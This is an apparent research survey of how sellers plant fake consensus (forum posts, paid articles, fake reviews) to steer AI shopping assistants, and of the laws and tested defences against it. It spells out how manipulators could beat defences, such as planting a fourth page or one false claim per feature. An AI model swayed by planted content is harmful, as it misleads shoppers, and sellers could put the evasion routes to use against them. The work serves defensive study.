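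An assistant can see a review site's alert about fake reviews only if it retrieves the page that carries it. An assistant that finds a restaurant through a "best of" list may never open the restaurant's Yelp page, and the text that a search tool returns may leave out the alert. Most businesses with fake reviews probably have no alert, so a missing alert is weak evidence of honesty. Yelp's and Trustpilot's warnings are also mostly about businesses, so they would seldom help someone choose between two purifiers.

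Even the platforms lack part of the evidence. When a seller recruits reviewers on Facebook, Facebook has the messages and Amazon has the reviews. Yelp made over 1,020 reports to sites including Facebook and Reddit about attempts to trade or pay for reviews, and the sites removed something in response to 60% of them. Amazon belongs to an industry coalition whose members share detection methods, which is easier than sharing customers' records but doesn't link a Facebook message to an Amazon order.

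A company that runs both the assistant and the platform has a clear advantage. Amazon uses generative AI to summarise reviews on its product pages, and it could check the accounts behind a review before including it in the summary. Google is in a similar position with local businesses because it runs Maps, a search index and Gemini. Samantaray (2026), in *New ways we're protecting businesses on Maps*, reports that people shared over 1 billion reviews on Google Maps in 2025. Restaurants were the easiest category to fake in FORGE, but they are also a category where one company could combine most of the useful records. No single company has as many of those records for an air purifier that people discuss on forums and blogs.

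### What Google's spam rules cover

For pages outside the review platforms, the search engine is the main gatekeeper. Google's definition of spam now includes attempts to manipulate generative AI responses in its search. According to PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026), Google made this clarification on 15 May 2026, and it applied existing rules to AI answers without adding new ones.

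Several of those rules fit the purifier case. Google's policies cover:

- creating many sites to hide the fact that one party is mass-producing content
- republishing copied text with a few synonyms changed
- buying an expired domain mainly to exploit its ranking
- sending someone a product in exchange for an article with a link
- posting spam on forums and blog comments

Google may rank sites that break its rules lower or remove them from its results. It does this using signals that an assistant doesn't have, and the assistant sees only the resulting list. The assistant may never read a suspicious page that drops from third place to twelfth, but it may still read one that drops to eighth, with no indication that Google lowered its ranking.

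Many of Google's specific spam rules concern links, copied text or pages of little value to readers, so they fit some planted pages poorly. A well-written article about the purifier, with original photographs and no link, has none of these features even if the maker paid for it. Google reserves the right to act against spam that isn't on its list, which would include an attempt to manipulate an AI answer, but it would first have to discover that the maker had paid for the article.

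Google asks publishers to mark paid links with a tag in the page's code, either "sponsored" or "nofollow". An assistant that received these tags could use them as a sign of payment, but they would mainly identify publishers who follow the rules. "Nofollow" also has other uses, so many tagged links involve no payment. A system that converts pages to plain text may also discard the tags.

The policies also help explain why a forum is such a good place to plant a recommendation. Google generally presumes that a new page matches the quality of the rest of its domain. A separate policy restricts third parties from publishing on a respected site mainly to benefit from its ranking, but it lists sites designed for user-generated content, such as forums, as acceptable. The rule against user-generated spam still covers individual posts, but Google has little reason to apply it to a fake answer about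 a purifier if it reads like an ordinary member's post.

Google's treatment of pages that borrow a host site's ranking also varies by location. It may penalise them outside the European Economic Area, but within the area it may instead rank that part of the site on its own merits. A shopper in London and one in Berlin could therefore see the same planted advertorial in different positions.

These Google rules apply only to Google's results. An assistant that uses another company's search engine depends on that company's rules and on any filtering the assistant's operator adds.

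### Which laws reach a planted article

The US and UK have both banned fake reviews, but they define a review differently, so their laws differ in how well they cover the open web. The table is an interpretation of official guidance, and the answer in a real case would depend on the facts.

| Planted item | US rule on reviews and testimonials | UK regime since April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Fake review on a marketplace | Covered | Covered |
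| Forum post by the maker posing as a customer | Probably covered, as a fake testimonial | Probably covered |
| "Best of" list on a site the maker secretly runs | Covered if it claims or implies independence | Probably covered if it claims experience of the product |
| Paid article on another company's site | Often outside the rule, though the broader FTC Act may apply | Probably covered as a review if it hides the payment |

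In the US, a forum post usually falls outside the definition of a consumer review, but it may be a testimonial. FTC staff define a testimonial as an advertising message that consumers are likely to take for the opinion or experience of a consumer or celebrity, and say testimonials can appear on social media. A post in which a maker praises its own purifier from a second account fits that definition well. Staff also say that advertising agencies and review brokers can be liable for writing or selling fakes, so a maker can't avoid the rule by hiring someone.

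The rule is harder to apply to paid articles. According to the same guidance, it covers endorsements by businesses and other organisations only through its ban on sellers passing off a site or organisation they control as independent. First Page Sage's method of placing praise for one client on other clients' websites may fall outside that provision, because the praised client doesn't control those sites. The FTC Act's general ban on deceptive practices could still apply.

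The rule puts little pressure on those who pass along fake reviews or testimonials. It doesn't require a retailer that merely hosts reviews to screen them, and shoppers can't sue under it. The staff guidance doesn't address an assistant that repeats a fake testimonial it found elsewhere.

The UK's definition is wider. The Competition and Markets Authority's *Fake reviews guidance* treats any review of a product or trader that is relevant to a buying decision as a consumer review, even if no consumer wrote it. The law firm Reed Smith reads this to include blogs, comments on product listings and opinions in videos. UK law also bans reviews that hide an incentive, so thirty accurate articles that a maker secretly paid for could break it.

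The UK regime also requires publishers to take reasonable and proportionate steps to prevent and remove fake reviews. The government's *Short guide for businesses* applies this requirement to reviews from any source, including reviews that someone else collated, and also covers overall scores based on fake reviews. *Consumer reviews and endorsements*, official guidance for businesses in Northern Ireland, lists search services among the formats a publisher is responsible for.

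An assistant that tells shoppers "owners praise how quiet it is" could plausibly count as a publisher of review information. The CMA (2026) says that consumer protection law applies to AI products, including personal agents that act for their users. But that statement is mostly about how companies treat the users of those products, and a paragraph of advice that blends reviews with blogs and specifications is less obviously review information than a star rating is. It is also unclear what counts as a reasonable step when the forum has the account records and the assistant's operator doesn't.

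China's Anti-Unfair Competition Law bans false or misleading commercial promotion about a product's quality, sales or user reviews, wherever it appears. It also bans businesses from helping others do this by organising fake transactions or reviews. On its face, the law covers fake expert articles and forum posts like those CCTV showed in March 2026. It less clearly covers an accurate article with a hidden sponsor, because the article misleads readers about who is behind it, not about the product.

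Enforcement has so far concentrated on more familiar kinds of fraud. Inside Privacy's *FTC and DOJ Continue Focus on Consumer Reviews Rule* describes a US complaint from May 2026 against Premium Home Service, which allegedly invented local repair companies, gave them business listings, and had employees and relatives post five-star reviews. In another case, the FTC alleged that employees and vendors wrote some of the reviews for TruHeight, which sells supplements for children's height, and that customers got free products or discounts for five-star reviews.

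TLT's *CMA steps up its crackdown on fake and misleading reviews* reports that the UK's CMA opened its first formal cases on fake reviews under the new law on 27 March 2026, which could lead to fines of up to 10% of global turnover. *Direct consumer enforcement* (Cochrane, 2026) counts 20 investigations by October and over £11.8 million in fines since April, but those totals cover every kind of consumer case.

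Regulators, unlike assistants and search engines, can demand private records from the seller, the agency and the forum and compare them. They could use those records to prove that one company paid for the three threads, the blogs and the lists about the purifier. This can take months or years, but the assistant has to answer the shopper right away.

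## Defence experiments: what reduces the effect of planted consensus, and at what cost

An assistant's operator can change how the assistant uses search results, though it can't demand a forum's login records. It can drop some recommendations, reorder the pages, tell the model to be careful, or make the model check the evidence before ranking anything. A defence is of little use if it removes most honest recommendations along with the planted products, so a good test measures how many of each it removes.

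### Telling the model to be suspicious

The simplest defence is an extra instruction. In FORGE, Luo and Chen told the models to be sceptical of unfamiliar brands that lacked enough support from several independent sources, and to rank such brands lower or leave them out. They repeated their main test, with the invented brand on the top three of ten pages. With the instruction, the average fooled rate rose by 10.5 percentage points, from 43% to 53%.

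The six closed models did much worse, with an average rise of 24 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 40% to 84% and GPT-5.4 from 21% to 51%, though o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 hardly changed. The six open-weight models improved by 3 points on average.

Luo and Chen think the instruction makes a model consider a brand it would otherwise have ignored in favour of familiar ones. The models may instead have simply followed the instruction. The invented brand appeared on three pages, while 49% of the real brands the models normally recommended appeared on fewer than three. By the standard in the prompt, the planted brand therefore had better support than about half of its rivals, and nothing on the pages showed that one party was behind all three. The closed models' usual picks also had less support than the open models' picks (55% appeared on fewer than three pages, against 42%), which fits the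 larger rise in the closed models. Repeating the test with a single planted page would help to separate the two explanations.

A similar instruction helped somewhat in SafeGEO, where Wen and colleagues told models to require clear support for important claims and to stay uncertain when sources disagreed. The share of tests in which the flawed product reached the top three fell by 15.1 percentage points for Gemma 4, 11.0 for Qwen3.6 and 2.8 for Devstral Small 2. Both studies tested Qwen3.6-27B, but FORGE's prompt made no difference to it. The studies differ in many ways, and one possible reason is that SafeGEO's seller controlled only one page. The other pages were truthful, so looking for support there could expose the false claims, whereas in FORGE a model that looked for support elsewhere could find two more planted pages.

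A warning can also make a model use both manipulated and honest sources less. *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested a fixed instruction to scrutinise sources that might be manipulated. With the instruction, GPT-5.5 relied on the manipulated page in 36% of its answers, down from 45% without it. But its use of the honest pages also fell, from 90% to 72% of the level in a test without manipulation.

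### Filters that remove honest brands

Luo and Chen also tried deleting suspicious brands from finished answers. Their prior-knowledge filter keeps a brand only if it also appears in the same model's answer to a request for five recommendations without any web pages. The filter removed the invented brand in 95% of cases but also removed 68% of the real brands, so a list of five real products would shrink to one or two.

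This filter does the most harm to honest new brands, because a good purifier launched after the model's training can't pass it, however strong the evidence on the pages. Some of the loss comes from comparing two lists of only five names. A model that knows twenty good purifiers could easily pick a different five each time, so a filter based on a longer list would probably reject fewer established brands, though it would still reject new ones. The 68% may also include some brands that deserved to be rejected, because Luo and Chen counted every real brand as legitimate, and real companies buy planted articles too.

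Their agreement filter ignores prior knowledge and counts how many of the ten pages mention a brand.

| Pages that must mention the brand | Invented brands removed | Real brands removed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2% | 49% |
| 4 | 90% | 63% |
| 5 | 91% | 74% |

The jump from 2% to 90% comes from the design of the test. The invented brand appeared on exactly three pages, so a filter that requires three pages keeps it and one that requires four removes it. If the seller planted a fourth page, the four-page filter would catch hardly any of the fakes but would still remove at least 63% of the real brands.

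The filter would then help the seller. If an answer recommends four real purifiers and one planted one, the filter leaves the planted purifier and, on average, 1.5 real ones, which raises the planted purifier's share of the recommendations from one in five to two in five. Raising the threshold to five pages would remove the planted purifier again, but it would leave only about one of the four real ones, and the seller could plant a fifth page.

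Extra pages also make the seller's campaign more persuasive. When the six open-weight models answered questions about electronics and appliances, the average fooled rate was 36% with three planted pages and 50% with five, so four would probably give about 43%. Applied to these rates, the filter's results imply that a four-page threshold would cut the fooled rate to about 4% against three planted pages but leave it at about 42% against four. These estimates combine results from different sets of models and products, but that is far from enough to explain the difference.

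Some sellers won't manage to get a fourth page into the top ten, but the American agency First Page Sage already places each client's praise on at least ten websites. An honest purifier maker with two good independent reviews can't produce two more on demand.

### Putting editorial pages first

FORGE's fourth defence reorders the evidence before the model reads it. It puts editorial pages first, then commercial pages, then user-generated ones, keeping the search engine's order within each group. On the six open-weight models, this lowered the fooled rate from 50.4% to 42.1%. The rate fell most for the three models that were fooled most often, including a drop of 16.9 points for Ministral 3.

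In the 1,350 paired tests, reordering prevented 219 failures but caused 106 new ones. These probably arose because Luo and Chen swapped the invented brand into the top three pages regardless of who could write on them. About 22% of those pages were editorial. If one ranked third, the defence could move it to first place, with the invented brand on it, and a planted page does the most harm there.

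A seller who can post only on forums wouldn't get that help, so the defence might work better against such a seller than the test suggests. But sellers can also publish on their own blogs. Luo and Chen classified 63 domains by hand and counted all others as commercial, so even a seller's obscure blog would rank above a forum full of real owners. A seller could also pay for an article in a publication the list treats as editorial.

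Reordering harms honest sellers less than the filters do, because it doesn't delete any brands. It could still hurt a small maker whose customers discuss its purifier only on forums. Luo and Chen don't report how reordering changed which real brands the models recommended.

### Checking one claim at a time

SafeGEO's most effective defence makes the model list the important claims about each product, with the evidence for and against them, before it ranks anything. In Wen and colleagues' example, the model has to note that a seller's page says the cheapest plan of a meeting-transcription service includes single sign-on, but the pricing page says it doesn't. For an air purifier, the model would note that the seller claims a true HEPA filter and that no other page confirms it.

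The table shows how often a flawed product reached the top three, averaged over the eight versions of the seller's page that resembled real sales material.

| What the model had to do | Gemma 4 | Qwen3.6 | Devstral Small 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 79.6% | 78.3% | 90.9% |
| Require clear support for claims | 64.5% | 67.3% | 88.2% |
| Compare claims across all the pages | 68.1% | 73.8% | 87.8% |
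| Ignore instructions in pages | 77.4% | 81.3% | 90.5% |
| Give a reason and cite lines for each pick | 64.6% | 85.8% | 93.2% |
| Check evidence claim by claim before ranking | 49.9% | 39.1% | 73.2% |
| No defence, but a truthful seller's page | 3.4% | 8.1% | 12.7% |

Claim checks cut the rate by up to 39.2 percentage points, but asking for reasons with citations made two of the three models worse. It also lowered the share of Gemma's top-three lists that included one of the best products from 68% to 50%. This instruction didn't require a separate check before ranking, so a model could choose first and then find lines on the seller's page to justify its choice.

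Even with claim checks, flawed products did far better than when the seller told the truth. Gemma's answers without a defence suggest why. In about half of the cases where the flawed product reached the top three, Gemma had cited the misleading lines and missed the flaw. If claim checks had prevented all of these cases and changed nothing else, the share of flawed products reaching Gemma's top three would have fallen from about 80% to about 40%. It fell to 50%, so the checks probably missed some of them.

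In some of the remaining cases, Gemma recognised the flaw and recommended the product anyway. All five defences left the final ranking to the model. An operator could instead use ordinary code to remove any purifier that the check had marked as failing a firm requirement. The code would need a rule for missing evidence. Treating a missing HEPA certificate as a failure would stop more false claims, but would also exclude a small maker with a good filter and a badly written website.

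Claim checks seem to do little harm to good products. With this defence, the share of answers with at least one of the best products in the top three rose from 68% to 70% for Gemma and from 61% to 70% for Qwen, but fell from 48% to 43% for Devstral. Wen and colleagues had renamed every product, so all of them were unfamiliar to the models. This makes the results better evidence about honest newcomers than the results for FORGE's filters, though the newcomers here didn't compete with famous brands. Every test of the defence included a manipulated page, so the results don't show whether the checks change recommendations when every seller is honest.

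### Counting each claim once

Hou, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *ANTIDOTE*, studied assistants that search a shop, then use reviews to rank the products. For their benchmark, ARSBench, they collected 2,085 products and 131,459 reviews in 20 categories from the Chinese shopping sites JD.com and Taobao. In a sample of reviews from four categories, only about 20% of the text was about a specific feature of the product or service, such as noise or delivery. Much of the rest was general enthusiasm.

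Hou and colleagues tested whether general enthusiasm could change a ranking. In each category, they took the product that a model ranked last and added a sentence to some of its reviews. These sentences praised the product without giving any new information about it, with claims such as that it was the buyer's best purchase ever or that everyone loved it. The more reviews the researchers altered, the higher the product rose, both with GPT-5.5 and with the open-weight Qwen3.5-122B.

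Their defence, called Sieve, rewrites the reviews before the ranking model sees them. A language model first extracts claims that connect a particular feature with an observation, such as "quiet at night", and discards empty praise. It then merges claims that mean the same thing, so "I can barely hear it" and "silent in the bedroom" become one positive entry about noise. For each claim $u$ about product $i$, Sieve records

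$$x_{i,u} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if at least one review makes the claim} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The ranking model receives this 1 or 0, but not the number of reviews behind it. It receives complaints as separate entries, so the same purifier can have both a positive and a negative entry for noise.

When every review contained empty praise, Sieve limited the product's rise to two places for both models. Without the merging step, the product rose 13 places with GPT-5.5 and 17 with Qwen. This difference is surprising because the extraction step should already have removed all the added sentences. That step probably turned some of them into claims, which the full version of Sieve then merged into a single entry.

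Sieve doesn't check whether a claim is true. In a harder test, Hou and colleagues added invented claims about relevant features to the reviews. The table shows how many places the last-ranked product rose in lists of about 50. Each cell gives the number for GPT-5.5 first, then Qwen.

| Defence | 20% of reviews altered | 60% altered | All altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 / 18 | 28 / 33 | 40 / 44 |
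| Prompt asking for caution | 12 / 16 | 25 / 24 | 37 / 39 |
| Defence adapted from SafeGEO | 10 / 13 | 21 / 22 | 30 / 30 |
| Sieve | 10 / 12 | 13 / 14 | 14 / 16 |

With Sieve, a seller gains little by repeating a lie, but most of the remaining effect is already present when a fifth of the reviews contain lies. Because of how Sieve is designed, one review could be enough for it to record each false claim. A purifier seller could therefore pay one recruit, instead of hundreds, to write that the filter lasts two years and the motor is silent. This would do less damage than hundreds of fake reviews do without a defence, but it would cost the seller far less.

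With Sieve, honest sellers no longer benefit when many real owners agree. If 500 owners call a purifier quiet and one says it rattles, Sieve gives the ranking model one positive and one negative entry. The model can receive the same two entries for a purifier that rattles for half its owners. A competitor could exploit this by planting one fake complaint about each feature. Hou and colleagues tested only attempts to promote a product, so they didn't measure how much such complaints would lower its rank.

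On ordinary reviews, Sieve slightly improved the recommendations. With GPT-5.5 on Taobao, the share of the top ten that another model judged suitable for the shopper rose from 56.0% to 57.1%. The shoppers were 100 invented profiles with preferences on things such as price, quality and warranties. This is some evidence that the summaries keep useful information, but it doesn't show whether buyers would end up with more faulty products.

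The other half of ANTIDOTE, called Forage, may help lesser-known brands. On one of the two shopping sites, a single brand filled nearly half of the first ten results. Forage looks for features that few of the retrieved products have, adds one to the query and searches again, up to four times. Someone looking for an air purifier might then also see models made for pet hair. Together, Forage and Sieve raised the share of suitable products to 58.2%, but they also increased the time for each answer from 20 to 34 seconds and more than doubled the text the models processed. The extra searches can also bring in more planted pages, which neither part of ANTIDOTE checks.

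### Detecting the writing instead of the source

*SCI-Defense* looks for text that argues for a product instead of describing it. A language model scores each listing for five persuasive techniques:

- appeals to authority
- claims of popularity
- urgency
- attacks on competitors
- a story that leads the reader to a verdict

In practice, one high score sends a listing to the bottom of the ranking. The detector caught 90% of attacks written as step-by-step reasoning and 96% of those written as customer reviews, and wrongly flagged 1.2% of honest texts.

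The detector also pushed only 0.6% of honest items out of the top three, compared with 4.0% for paraphrasing every listing and 4.5% for cutting every listing to 500 characters. But if only one listing in 100 were manipulated, fewer than half of the listings it flagged would actually be manipulated. The paper's affiliations include TopCited.ai, a company that already uses the system and so has a commercial interest in the result.

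The detector was weaker on web pages, where it caught 50% of the reasoning attacks and 77% of the review attacks. It also caught only about 3% of listings with added statistics and fewer than 1% of listings that named a wide range of users and settings. When Hou and colleagues put invented claims in every review, a product rose 32 to 35 places despite a version of this defence. A forum answer that calmly says a purifier is quiet may use none of the five techniques, and thirty such answers would look no more suspicious than one because the detector scores each text separately.

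Li and colleagues trained a program to recognise pages rewritten to attract assistants. Each training example paired an original page with a rewritten version containing the same facts, and the program learned to rank the original higher. They also gave the model written guidelines drawn from cases where the defence had succeeded or failed. Across five models, the share of answers that relied on the rewritten page fell from 50.3% to 6.2%. Use of the other pages rose from 88% to 94% of its level in a test without rewriting.

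That is a large reduction, but each test had only one rewritten page among ten, so the result is weak evidence about fake consensus. The rewritten pages also kept their original facts, so a purifier maker that reorganised its own accurate page to make it easier for assistants to use could lose its place, even if it met all of Martinez's criteria for honest optimization. Li and colleagues' measure of harm to honest pages does not count this harm, because it treats the rewritten page as the attack. *SCI-Defense* tested for it more directly and flagged only 1.7% of listings rewritten for fluency, clarity or vocabulary.

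### Guarantees, and grouping pages by origin

Some defences have certified robustness, a mathematical guarantee that planted pages can change the result only by a limited amount, whatever those pages contain, as long as certain conditions hold. *PRA-RAG* (2026) converts combinations of retrieved passages into lists of numbers and uses the centre of a cluster that covers the majority of them. In one test, the attack succeeded 1% of the time, and accuracy without an attack hardly changed.

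Following the majority is useful when most honest pages give the same right answer, but honest pages disagree about which product to recommend. In FORGE's original search results, the ten pages for a query had between 6.8 and 9.5 different main brands on average, depending on the category. Three pages planted for one purifier could therefore form the largest group even though honest pages outnumber them. A strict majority rule would reject the planted purifier and almost every real one.

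A guarantee may also cover only a certain number of planted pages, which a campaign can exceed by publishing more. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025) gives conditions under which its defence holds against, for example, three planted documents.

Grouping pages by who is behind them would address fake consensus more directly, because extra pages from the same seller would add no weight. None of the defences above does this. Sieve merges matching claims whether they come from one seller or a hundred separate customers, and FORGE's reordering considers only the type of site. Fine-tuning can teach a small model to discount repetition, but this doesn't identify which pages share an owner.

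FORGE's results give a rough idea of what grouping might achieve. On electronics and appliances, the open-weight models' fooled rate was 36% with three planted pages at the top and 13% with one. If an assistant recognised that the three pages had one owner and kept only the first, the rate might fall by more than 20 points without removing any real brand. However, finding the owner is difficult, and grouping pages by similar wording or publication date instead could merge several independent reviews of a genuine new purifier into one.

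### Sellers who know the defence

Most of these experiments test a defence against attacks that were not designed to get around it. Wen and colleagues, for example, ran all five of their defences on the same manipulated pages. A seller who knew that the assistant checked each claim could leave out the product's flaws and avoid any claim that another page contradicts.

Hou and colleagues tested an attacker who knew how Sieve worked. The last-ranked product rose five places with GPT-5.5 and seven with Qwen, compared with two for ordinary empty praise. But they didn't allow this attacker to add claims about the product, which is the obvious way around Sieve. The test with invented claims, in which the product rose 14 to 16 places, is therefore a better guide to what an informed seller could do.

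*SCI-Defense* tested partly adapted attacks, shortened to the length of honest listings. These reached the top three 17.5–19% of the time instead of 51%, but the detector hardly reduced that rate further. The paper leaves a full test against an attacker who knows the scoring rules to future work.

Li and colleagues' program still worked well on four rewriting methods it had not seen in training, which is useful evidence that it can handle new tools. But its code is public, so a seller could build a copy and keep rewriting a page until it passed, as Yang and colleagues' program did with fake customer profiles.

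The prior-knowledge filter is harder to get around because new pages can't change which brands a model learned in training. An unknown seller would have to get its purifier into the training data of a later model or sell it under a name the model already recommends. An honest newcomer has the same problem, because the filter can't distinguish a good but unknown purifier from an invented one.
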